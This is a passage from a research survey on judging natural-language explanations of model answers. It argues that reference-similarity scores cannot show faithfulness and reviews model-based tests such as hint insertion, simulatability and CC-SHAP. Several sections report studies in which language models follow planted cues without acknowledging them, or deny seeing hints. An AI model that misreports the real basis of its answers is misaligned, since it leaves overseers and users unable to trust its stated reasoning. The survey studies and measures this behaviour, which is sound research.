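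Studies without human ratings are harder to interpret. *Beyond Task Performance* (2023) reports that prompted multimodal models had much lower CIDEr scores on VQA-X than a smaller fine-tuned model, and that adding examples to the prompt raised their scores significantly. It describes CIDEr as a measure of "syntactic similarity" but still concludes that the models' explanations were poor. The examples may have taught the models to reason better, or just to write like the annotators. Sun reports that a model guided by highlighted words or similar explanations scored higher than both a fine-tuned and a prompted baseline on BLEU and BERTScore, but this result is ambiguous in the same way.

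Fine-tuning does not always raise similarity to the references. In *CAuSE* (2025), it raised the BLEU-1 of LLaVA's explanations of hateful memes from 0.09 to 0.40, while BERTScore barely changed (0.889 to 0.894), which looks like a change of wording. But on e-SNLI-VE, it left LLaVA's BLEU-1 at 0.22 and lowered PaLiGemma's from 0.27 to 0.19. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) found that including examples in the prompt raised BLEU and ROUGE on e-SNLI only slightly.

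Prompted models' explanations differ from the references partly because they give different reasons. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts explanations of the same e-SNLI-style label into types. Models guided by these types wrote explanations closer to the human ones than models given highlighted words or no guidance. The explanations based on highlighted words were also longer, at about 28 words for GPT-4o, and had lower BLEU and ROUGE-L. The reasons and the length changed together, so the study can't separate their effects.

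Similarity can be useless for judging prompted models when many answers are equally good. In *Defeasible Visual Entailment* (2024), GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 wrote sentences to strengthen or weaken a hypothesis about a photograph, and people rated all 812 of them. The Spearman correlations of BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore with these ratings ranged from −0.03 to −0.20. This task is more open-ended than explaining an answer, so it probably shows the problem at its worst.

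### Evidence in the scores' favour

CIDEr gives little weight to phrases that are common across the dataset, which is why random explanations did so badly on it. It can also detect a change of content when the style stays the same, as in the FOIL test, which pairs correct captions with copies in which one word is wrong. *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) reports that CIDEr was higher for the correct caption in 82.5% of pairs with one reference and 90.6% with four, compared with 66.5% and 82.6% for BLEU.

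More references help most when they add valid wordings or reasons that the others lack. Freitag and colleagues found that adding references did not make BLEU agree better with people than a single good reference did. Two ordinary translations shared the same translationese, and the paraphrases added few matches that the ordinary translations lacked. In CLEVR-X, a program writes up to ten versions of each explanation, with different synonyms and word orders. A model that writes "The cylinder is tiny" gets a perfect BLEU-4 score even if another version says "small". But all the versions give the same reason, so they allow for different wording but not for a second valid reason.

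The correlations of about 0.4 on VQA-X also suggest that the scores measure more than style. All four models in e-ViL had learned from the dataset's own explanations, so they presumably shared much of its style and probably differed little from each other in style. The scores must therefore have reflected something else that raters cared about. But because the models' styles were probably so similar, the correlations provide little evidence about how the scores would behave for a prompted model with a very different style.

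Automatic scores and human ratings can also improve together. In *Improving VQA and its Explanations by Comparing Competing Explanations* (2020), a model that could draw on human explanations of similar questions got better automatic scores than an earlier system, and also did better when people compared its explanations with human-written ones. The explanations it drew on supplied both reasons and phrasing, but the higher ratings make it unlikely that the model had only learned to imitate style.

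### Judge models that see the reference

A judge model can recognize that "grinning from ear to ear" means the same as "a big smile". Whether it would also accept "her team just scored a goal" depends on its inputs and instructions. If it is told to rate how well the explanation matches the reference, it must give the explanation about the goal a lower score to be correct. If it is told to rate whether the explanation justifies the answer, it has to check the photograph for signs of a goal, because the reference can't show whether there was one.

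Captioning studies have tested judges with and without references. These are Kendall correlations with human ratings, as reported by Koyama and colleagues, for judges that also see the image or video:

| Judge | Test set | Without references | With references |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGEL | Flickr8k-Expert (photographs) | 0.599 | 0.590 |
| G-VEval | Flickr8k-Expert | 0.597 | 0.587 |
| FLEUR | Flickr8k-Expert | 0.530 | 0.519 |
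| RIGEL | Composite (photographs) | 0.643 | 0.661 |
| RIGEL | VATEX-EVAL (videos), one reference | 0.421 | 0.456 |
| RIGEL | VATEX-EVAL, nine references | 0.421 | 0.508 |

On photographs, references made little difference and sometimes made judgments slightly worse. They helped more on videos, where a judge can more easily miss something. CLAIR, which is given references but no image, scored only 0.488 on Flickr8k-Expert, so a judge gains more from the photograph than from a reference. None of these tests isolates explanations that give a valid reason other than the reference's, so a reference may still make a judge unfairly harsh on them.

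*Believing without Seeing* (2025) avoids the issue by scoring explanations without a reference. One score checks whether the details in an explanation match the image, and another checks whether the explanation rules out other answers. Some answers counted as wrong because they weren't on the dataset's accepted list, but their explanations did well on both scores. A judge that treated the dataset's answer as the only correct one would have rejected them.

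### An experiment to settle the charge

Each existing study varies one thing and leaves others uncontrolled. A better experiment would vary style and content separately on the same questions. Researchers could take 300 VQA-X questions and find three reasons for each answer: the reference's reason (A), a second valid reason (B) and a bad one (C). Writers would then phrase each reason in the style of the dataset and in the style of a current chat model, giving 1,800 explanations. Other people would confirm that both versions give the same reason. Some of the bad reasons should closely resemble the reference, as "a big frown" does, because these are the hardest to catch with overlap scores.

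For any score S, three differences in average score would separate the causes:

- style effect = S(A, dataset style) − S(A, chat style)
- reason effect = S(A, dataset style) − S(B, dataset style)
- quality effect = S(B, dataset style) − S(C, dataset style)

Dividing each effect by the score's standard deviation would make the effects comparable across scores. Raters who never see the reference would judge the same 1,800 texts, and researchers would compute the same three effects from their ratings. A good measure of plausibility should have a large quality effect and a reason effect near zero. Its style effect need not be zero, since people like some styles better than others, but it should be no larger than the raters'. If a score's style effect exceeds its quality effect while the raters show the opposite, that score measures imitation of style more than plausibility.

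An easier version of this test needs no new ratings. Researchers could rewrite the references in the style of a prompted model, as Freitag and colleagues did for translation, then rescore a fine-tuned model and a prompted model against them. If the fine-tuned model's lead disappears, it came from style. The rewriting has to be drastic, because when Freitag and colleagues first asked linguists simply to paraphrase 100 sentences, the linguists made only minor changes and the scores hardly moved.

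## Why a score that never consults the model cannot establish faithfulness

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found a score that tracked plausibility perfectly and ignored style. The score still could not show that an explanation is faithful. The argument has three premises:

- Faithfulness relates an explanation to the process by which a particular model reached its answer.
- A reference-based score depends only on the explanation and the reference, and in some versions on the question, image or answer as well.
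- The person who wrote the reference knew nothing about the model's process.

If the model's process changes but the explanation and the reference stay the same, the score stays the same, even when the change makes a faithful explanation unfaithful.

The field's notation reflects the first premise. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, write a faithfulness metric as F(x, y, ε, M), where x is the input, y the answer, ε the explanation and M the model. A reference-based score can be written as S(x, y, ε, r), where r is the reference, and it uses at most these four inputs. It doesn't use M, and r carries no information about M because the annotators of e-SNLI and VQA-X finished their work years before most of the models that researchers now test were built.

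A better score would not help if it still never consulted M. Even a judge model that sees the question and the photograph has no more information about M than BLEU does. This argument assumes that the reference's writer had no information about M, which can fail if researchers derive the reference from M itself.

The argument assumes that the explanation stays the same while the model's reasoning varies. In practice, a model that reasons differently may also explain itself differently, which would change the score. Scores could therefore still correlate with faithfulness across real explanations.

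### Right half the time

The two models that labelled the pickup-truck pair a contradiction show how bad the problem can get. Model A compared the sentences, and model B used only the word "sleeping". Each has one faithful explanation:

- e_A: "A man leaning over a truck is awake."
- e_B: "Hypotheses that contain 'sleeping' are usually contradictions."

A faithfulness measure should rank e_A above e_B for model A, and e_B above e_A for model B. A score that doesn't depend on the model gives the same ranking for both. If there are no ties, it is right for one model and wrong for the other, so over any number of such pairs it is right exactly half the time, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

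If a judge model's ranking is random and puts e_A first with probability p, the judge is right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model B, so its average accuracy is still 1/2. The same is true of a panel of experts who read only the question, the answer and the two explanations.

Researchers can build pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. Zaman and Srivastava do this by altering facts that a model relies on. In one of their examples, the question is how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, and the correct answer is 2. A model altered to treat countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture also answers 2. A human reference would presumably name the grape and the kiwifruit. An explanation that names the same two would score well for the altered model, although that model counted the countertop instead of the grape.

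The half-right result holds only if each explanation is unfaithful to the other model, which is not always true. Zaman and Srivastava also have an analogy task in which one model has lost the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but both retain the fact that it is a city there. "Paris is a city in France" could be faithful to either. The result also requires counting both models equally. If most real models resemble model A, a score that always ranks e_A higher will be right most of the time.

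### If models usually reason as annotators do

The best argument for using similarity as evidence of faithfulness is that a good reason may appeal to people and also be the one the model used. For example, people explain an answer by saying that a man leaning over a truck is awake because that is a good reason for the answer, and a capable model may well have used it too.

A small illustration shows how far this can go. Suppose every answer rests on one of two reasons, the annotators' reason or a shortcut, and a share q of answers rest on the annotators' reason. Each explanation states one of the two, and the choice is independent of which reason the model used. Explanations that state the annotators' reason match the reference and score high. Then:

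- P(faithful | matches the reference) = q
- P(faithful | does not match) = 1 − q

Suppose explanations that match the human reference are faithful with probability q, and the others with probability 1 − q. If half of the explanations match, Pearson's correlation between matching and faithfulness is 2q − 1. At q = 0.9, the correlation is 0.8, which is strong. At q = 0.5, it is 0, so the score is useless. At q = 0.3, it is −0.4, because only 30% of matching explanations are faithful, compared with 70% of the others.

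The explanations and their scores can be identical in all three cases. Only q differs, and a researcher has to test the model to measure it, because q depends on how the model reaches its answers. The hypothesis-only network that Camburu and colleagues cite shows that a shortcut is often available in e-SNLI, but not how often a given model uses it. The value of q probably also varies between inputs. Even if it averages 0.9, the score would mislead on the kinds of input where the model relies on shortcuts, which are the ones someone debugging the model most wants to find.

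The independence assumption is questionable, because a model's explanation may depend partly on what it did. Suppose the model states the annotators' reason 90% of the time when it used that reason, and 40% of the time when it used the shortcut. The probabilities become:

| | Matching explanation is faithful | Other explanation is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9, explanation independent of process | 0.90 | 0.10 |
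| q = 0.9, explanation partly dependent | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| q = 0.3, explanation independent of process | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| q = 0.3, explanation partly dependent | 0.49 | 0.93 |

If the reason a model reports depends on the reason it used, its explanations are more trustworthy whether or not they match the human reference, and the gain is larger for those that don't match. If the model always reported the reason it used, every explanation would be faithful, and a low score would mean only that the model had used a shortcut and reported it. Real explanations also mix several reasons and leave things out, so these numbers should not be read as estimates.

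### Reasons that leave out a cause

A model may give a plausible reason for an answer that depended on something else. Researchers can find out how often this happens by planting an influence in the prompt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority figure. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these biases systematically influenced models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning never mentioned them.

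Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, applied this test to newer models. They asked each question once without a cue and once with one, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switched to B, a judge model checked whether its reasoning described the cue's influence. One question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The right answer is Mississippian. When the cue favored Hohokam, one response that didn't describe the cue's influence stated that the Hohokam "is associated with the temple-mound builders" and grew maize and squash.

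DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, described the professor's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for a related model without that training. Two other reasoning models did so in 47% and 68% of cases. When the only cue was the user doubting the answer and asking "Are you sure?", the models rarely, if ever, mentioned its influence. Some switches would have happened anyway, since models changed 1–5% of their answers without any cue, but the cues changed 10–30% of the reasoning models' answers.

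Later results vary widely. Young reports that Chen and colleagues (2025, not the captioning study) found faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 open-weight models with six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 got 74.8%, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The rates also depended on the method of checking, as one classifier labeled 69.7% of the responses faithful and another 82.6%. So the rates are poor estimates of how honest models are in general, and they predate the newest models. But models in every study sometimes left out a hint that changed their answer.

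The choice of which text to treat as the explanation matters even more. Reasoning models write out their work at length, in what are called thinking tokens, before the answer that users see. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A short human reference resembles the visible answer much more than the thinking, so a researcher who grades by similarity would probably grade the text that more often leaves out the hint. Reading both texts doesn't completely solve the problem. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young found no acknowledgment of the hint in either text in 11.8% of 10,506 cases where models followed a misleading hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some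 models have denied seeing any hint.

A reference makes such omissions pay. Suppose the professor had picked the right answer, the model had followed the professor, and the reference was "The Mississippian culture built earthen mounds and grew maize". Here are two invented explanations:

- "The Mississippian culture built mounds and grew maize and squash": BLEU-1 = 0.8
- "I was unsure, but the professor chose the Mississippian culture": BLEU-1 = 0.3

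The person who wrote the reference never saw the professor's opinion, so mentioning it can only lower the overlap.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour without them. The researchers asked models pairs of opposite questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 99% of responses when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In one response, it explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered no in 63% of responses when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, this time arguing that the comparison is meaningless for places on different continents.

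The hemisphere explanation is correct and would match a human reference well. The only reason to doubt that it describes the model's process is that the model got the reversed question wrong, when a fixed geographical rule should have produced a yes. A benchmark that scores explanations only for correct answers, as *e-ViL* does, would discard this evidence along with the wrong answer.

Across 4,834 pairs, the rate of this inconsistency ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. The low rates suggest that some models reason consistently on simple comparisons, though consistency alone doesn't prove faithfulness. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, instead of making it invent reasons for an answer it is already biased towards. However, they found signs of the bias in the model's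 internal state before the reasoning began.

Zaman and Srivastava (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025) object to treating every omitted hint as unfaithfulness. An explanation compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it may leave out one cause while reporting others accurately. To test this, they generated many responses to each question. With a professor's hint, a small Gemma model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the hint in at least one of 16 responses. The chance stayed below 50% for two other small models. When the hint was a black square or a metadata tag, extra attempts made little difference.

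Their objection weakens any claim about what share of explanations is unfaithful. But if one of 16 attempts mentions the professor, that does little to help a user who reads only one of the others. Comparing an explanation with a reference also can't show whether an omission harmlessly shortens the explanation or hides the main cause of the answer, because the reference leaves out the hint too.

### Studies that measured both on the same systems

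Very few studies report reference similarity and faithfulness for the same systems. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, did this with e-UG, the best-rated model in *e-ViL*. It has one module that picks the answer and another that writes the explanation. The writing module normally receives the question, the answer and the answering module's internal features, which are the numbers from which that module picks its answer. Ambsdorf trained versions in which the writing module received less:

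| Writing module receives | VQA-X METEOR | VQA-X BERTScore | e-SNLI-VE METEOR | e-SNLI-VE BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and features | 20.56 | 86.37 | 19.24 | 81.56 |
| Features only | 20.66 | 85.95 | 19.39 | 81.61 |
| Question and answer only | 21.63 | 86.61 | 19.15 | 81.19 |
| Answer only | 17.97 | 83.43 | 8.75 | 75.02 |

The version given only the question and answer had no access to the photograph or to how the other module reached its answer, so its explanations could be faithful only by coincidence, as in the illustration with q. Yet its scores were practically the same as the full model's, and slightly higher on VQA-X. For a photograph of someone on a horse and the hypothesis that a person is ordering an omelette at a diner, this version wrote that a person can't be "at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time". Ambsdorf noticed such groundless details, but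 the scores didn't reflect them.

On VQA-X, even the version that received only the answer kept 87% of the full model's METEOR score and 97% of its BERTScore. On e-SNLI-VE, where the answer is one of three labels, this version did much worse.

This is the clearest evidence that an explanation can score high on similarity without any connection to the model's process. This evidence doesn't show that the full model was faithful, since a module can receive information and ignore it.

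Ambsdorf also computed faithfulness measures, one of which compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation. On this measure, for the input words on e-SNLI-VE, the version with only internal features scored 0.65, the full model 0.52 and the version without features 0.45. This is the expected order, and across five versions the measure had a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with METEOR. But the five METEOR scores were within 0.43 points of each other, and the full model's METEOR score had differed by 0.36 between Kayser and colleagues' training and Ambsdorf's. On VQA-X, the correlation was −0.33. On another of Ambsdorf's measures, adapted from sufficiency, the version without features had the best result for the input words on both datasets, so the faithfulness measures were also inconsistent with each other.

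Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) provide a larger comparison in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*. They trained models on human explanations in three ways: with no added information, with a list of influential input words added to the prompt, or with the same information fed into the network as a graph. To test faithfulness, they inserted adjectives into the input. If an insertion changed the answer but the new explanation didn't mention the inserted word, they counted the instance as unfaithful.

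Their published averages for seven systems built on the language model T5 give these Pearson correlations between similarity and faithfulness (100% minus the share of unfaithful instances):

| Dataset | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| ComVE (statements that defy common sense) | 0.92 | −0.55 |
| ECQA | −0.71 | −0.76 |

On e-SNLI, the graph versions improved both faithfulness and BLEU, reducing unfaithful instances from 17.7% to 10–11% and raising BLEU from 15.4 to about 16.4. On ECQA, the three systems with influential words in the prompt had the highest BLEU, at 15.3 to 16.0, but also the most unfaithful instances, at 25% to 33%. On ComVE, BLEU and BERTScore gave opposite results. A researcher who looked only at e-SNLI might have concluded that BLEU was a good measure of faithfulness.

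The comparison covers only seven related systems, and the test checks only for a single inserted word. The test may also favour explanations that copy the input. The e-SNLI references reuse words from the input, so a model that imitates them well will tend to repeat an inserted adjective whether or not doing so explains anything. That could account for some of the agreement on e-SNLI. On ECQA, all the systems built on another model, BART, were unfaithful on 100% of the instances tested, while their BLEU ranged from 10.7 to 17.9. Such a uniform result may reflect a weakness in the test, but it is also no evidence that similarity tracks faithfulness.

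Other work in Sun's thesis found that the explanations people favour are not always the most faithful. Highlights made of linked phrases agreed well with human annotations but did poorly on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness on which single highlighted words did best. In a fact-checking study, people found one method's explanations of the model's uncertainty more helpful, although another method's were more faithful.

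### Training a model to resemble its references

Most fine-tuned explainers learn by imitating human explanations, and researchers often choose among training runs by similarity, as Yuan and colleagues did with BLEU. In the illustration with partly dependent explanations, 87% of all explanations are faithful at q = 0.9, and 69% at q = 0.3. Suppose training makes the model state the annotators' reason every time, without changing how it answers. The faithful share then equals q, so it rises from 87% to 90% in the first case and falls from 69% to 30% in the second. Similarity reaches its maximum in both cases. The model also stops reporting shortcuts in both, even at q = 0.9, where the faithful share rose.

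Training might instead change how the model answers, by teaching it to use the reasons people give. That would raise q and make imitation more faithful. The evidence that training does this is thin. Kayser and colleagues found that learning to explain improved accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, but Ambsdorf's versions of e-UG, whose answering modules had the same design, differed by up to 3 points on VQA-X. Accuracy is also only indirect evidence, because a model can become more accurate by finding better shortcuts.

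Chua and Evans tested another training signal that is also computed without access to the model's process. Many chat models are trained with a reward model, which scores whole responses by how much people would like them. Chua and Evans had no access to the reward models used in training, so they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses to the same question, one that admitted the cue's influence and one that didn't. GPT-4o tended to prefer the response that didn't admit it, for every model and cue they tested. A grader that isn't shown that the model switched its answer may treat an honest admission as confusion. This is only indirect evidence about human references, but a reference that never mentions the cue would also favor responses that leave it out.

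Leaving explanations ungraded during training isn't enough by itself to make them faithful. DeepSeek-R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers and ignored the reasoning, which may be why its explanations mentioned cues more often. But Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

One early attempt, Wu and Mooney's FME, kept the human references and added a check on the model. According to Ambsdorf, Wu and Mooney dropped a reference from training if the image regions behind it differed too much from those behind the model's answer. They also penalized the model for such differences. The match between the two sets of regions improved by 7% with the filter and by another 11% with the penalty. But training was designed to increase this match, so the improvement is weak evidence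 that the explanations became more faithful in any other respect.

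## Measures that test the model itself

Since 2023, researchers have developed several faithfulness measures that test the model itself. In some, they change the question or the model's written reasoning and see what happens to the answer. In others, they compute which words in the question influenced the answer, or check whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. These measures provide indirect evidence about the model's process, and each rests on an assumption that may be false.

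### Counterfactual edits

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the word-insertion test that Yuan and colleagues later used. In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction", with the explanation "A man is not a tall person." That explanation doesn't mention "blue", so it counts as unfaithful under this test.

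Atanasova and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into each input, and also tried insertions from a network trained to change the model's answer. For up to 37% of inputs on e-SNLI, 52% on ComVE and 59% on CoS-E, they found at least one insertion that changed the answer but wasn't mentioned in the explanation. These figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful, because one failure among many attempts was enough to count an input, and more attempts would have found more failures.

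The test assumes that the inserted word is a reason for the new answer. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion might instead shift the model's focus to another part of the input. Sun notes that the test provides no information about the explanation if the answer stays the same.

A model can also pass the test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because that includes the inserted word. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points this out and adds that the test ignores how much an insertion changes the model's probabilities. The test counts a rise in a label's probability from 49% to 51% as a change of answer, but not a rise from 1% to 49%.

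They therefore measure two quantities for each insertion:

- impact = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of label y before and after the insertion
- mention = 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word, and 0 if not

Their score is Pearson's correlation, over many insertions, between the impact of the inserted word and whether the explanation mentions it. In one example, the hypothesis is "The horses are scrawny", and inserting "joyous" before "horses" in the premise had an impact of 0.7. The new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." Mentioning a word with a large impact raises the correlation, and mentioning one with no impact lowers it, so copying the input no longer helps.

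The two versions can give opposite results. These are for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards:

| Dataset | Unfaithful by the original test | Correlation of impact and mention |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA's explanations look the most faithful on the original test and the least faithful on the correlation measure. They tend to be long and repeat much of the input, so they mention inserted words whether or not those words affected the model's prediction.

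The correlation still covers only single adjectives and adverbs, and it doesn't measure whether the explanation uses the word sensibly. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) extends the idea from words to concepts, comparing each concept's effect on the answer with how often the explanations imply that the concept influenced it.

### Simulatability

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. Suppose model B, which labelled the pickup-truck pair using only the word "sleeping", gets a new premise, "A man lies in bed with his eyes closed", and the same hypothesis, "The man is sleeping." The model will again output "contradiction". An observer will predict this if the explanation they read was that hypotheses with "sleeping" are usually contradictions. If they read instead that a man leaning over a truck is awake, they will probably predict "entailment".

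The observer might also have guessed right without any explanation, so researchers subtract that accuracy:

- gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it
- normalized gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on recent models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, given the patient's age, blood pressure and other details. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the questions and explained their answers. Five language models, four of them also among the eighteen, then predicted each model's answer about a similar case, usually a real one that differed in at most two details. They predicted once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it, for 7,000 pairs of cases.

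Explanations improved prediction accuracy for all 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, about 35% of the possible improvement.

These gains show that the explanations were informative, but perhaps any sensible explanation of the same answer would have helped. Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping in explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain. This suggests that a model's explanations draw on some information about itself that other models lack. However, the substitutes still provided 88–95% of the gain. They may have helped because the models reason alike, or just because they made the original answer seem less likely to change. Without explanations, the predictors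 overestimated how often the answer would change. For example, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with 18% when it had the explanation.

The averages also hide serious failures. Depending on the model, about 6–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. The normalized gain was 43% on diabetes questions but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions significantly worse.

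The gains may not extend to ordinary use either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two Qwen models on real-world transcripts, with five predictors ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. It found that the models' explanations did not help the predictors. Training the models to explain themselves better helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations became more specific and were often wrong.

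Simulatability assumes that the observer uses the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that language models can ignore it and rely on what they already know about the task. An observer that does this will predict no better even when given a perfectly faithful explanation. Human observers are a useful check, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and models.

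### Altering the written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, researchers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways:

- **Early answering:** cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer.
- **Adding mistakes:** put an error into one step and let the model continue from there.
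- **Paraphrasing:** reword the beginning and let the model continue.
- **Filler tokens:** replace all of the reasoning with dots.

In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The answer changed when the reasoning did, which suggests that the model was using its written reasoning. If it had still answered 7.2%, it would have been ignoring its stated steps.

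The model's reliance on its reasoning varied widely across eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Having the reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of elementary science questions. Filler tokens did not raise accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come merely from more time to compute. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected accuracy, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters relied on its reasoning more than one with 175 billion did, perhaps because the larger model could answer more questions without reasoning.

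These tests assume that if an explanation is faithful, the answer depends on the written text. That is a stricter requirement than describing the process accurately. A model could work out 7.2% before writing anything and then report the multiplication it had done. The explanation would be accurate even though changing the text would not change the answer. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning can be faithful even if the model wrote it after settling on an answer, and that reasoning the model does use can be unfaithful. Siegel and colleagues call dependence on the text "causal" faithfulness, to distinguish it from the "explanatory" kind that their test measures. Causal tests can't assess an explanation written after the answer, because changing it can't affect an answer the model has already given.

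### CC-SHAP

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) proposes CC-SHAP, which, without editing any text, compares how much each input token contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation.

To find a token's contribution, they hide random sets of input tokens and measure how much the probability of the model's output changes, on average, when that token is visible. This average, φⱼ for token j, is called a Shapley value. The calculation then has three steps:

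1. Divide each φⱼ by the sum of the absolute values of all the φ's, so that the contributions are on a common scale.
2. Do this for the answer and for every token of the explanation, then average the results over the explanation's tokens.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher means more consistent.

Here are invented contributions for models A and B, which both explained the pickup-truck pair with "A man leaning over a truck is awake":

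| | "sleeping" | "leans" | "truck" | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's answer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91 |
| Model B's answer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| The explanation, in both models | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | |

Model B's answer depended mostly on "sleeping" and its explanation on the other two words, so it scores lower although the text is identical.

CC-SHAP is based on the assumption that a model relies on the same input tokens, to a similar degree, when producing an answer and a faithful explanation of it. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this similarity necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Two models could rely on the same words but combine them differently, and CC-SHAP wouldn't detect the difference.

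### Disagreement between the measures

Parcalabescu and Frank also compared CC-SHAP with earlier tests on 11 models and five tasks. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. For GPT-2, an old and weak model, each of the five tests of written reasoning gave a pass rate of either 0% or 100%. This happened because GPT-2 almost never changed its answer, which is a pass in some of these tests and a failure in others.

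They concluded that all of these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency (whether a model's outputs fit together), and that nobody has yet measured faithfulness itself. A model's answers and explanations could be consistent even if unrelated internal processes produced them. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, also treats several tests of written reasoning as forms of self-consistency.

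Despite this objection, inconsistency is still evidence of unfaithfulness, and consistency across many varied tests makes unrelated processes less likely. But passing one test is weak evidence of faithfulness, especially when another test may give the opposite result. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three ways of measuring faithfulness can rank explanations differently. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found that two measures often disagreed about which of a model's explanations were faithful.

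Even a single test can give unstable results, as Young's differing rates for planted hints showed. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports results from three classifiers that checked the same 10,276 responses. Their rates for one type of hint differed by 43.4 percentage points, and the ranking of models reversed depending on the classifier.

### Testing the measures on edited models

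To find out which measures work, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. Zaman and Srivastava got them from their pairs of altered models, which give the same answer for different reasons. They then computed each measure's diagnosticity, which is how often it ranks a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one:

D(F) = (1/|Z|) × Σ 1[F(uᵢ) > F(vᵢ)]

Z is the set of test pairs, uᵢ is the faithful explanation in pair i, vᵢ is the unfaithful one, and F is the measure. The bracketed term is 1 if F scores uᵢ higher than vᵢ and 0 otherwise. Random scores would give about 0.50.

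They used four tasks:

- **Fact-checking:** "Is Rihanna a singer?" One altered model believes she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, so both answer no.
- **Analogies:** questions such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___", for the two models that differ on whether Paris is a capital.
- **Counting:** questions like the one about the countertop, grape and kiwifruit.
- **Multi-step reasoning:** for example, whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan or to Julius Caesar, with the number of Genghis Khan's children changed from 16 to 7 or 11.

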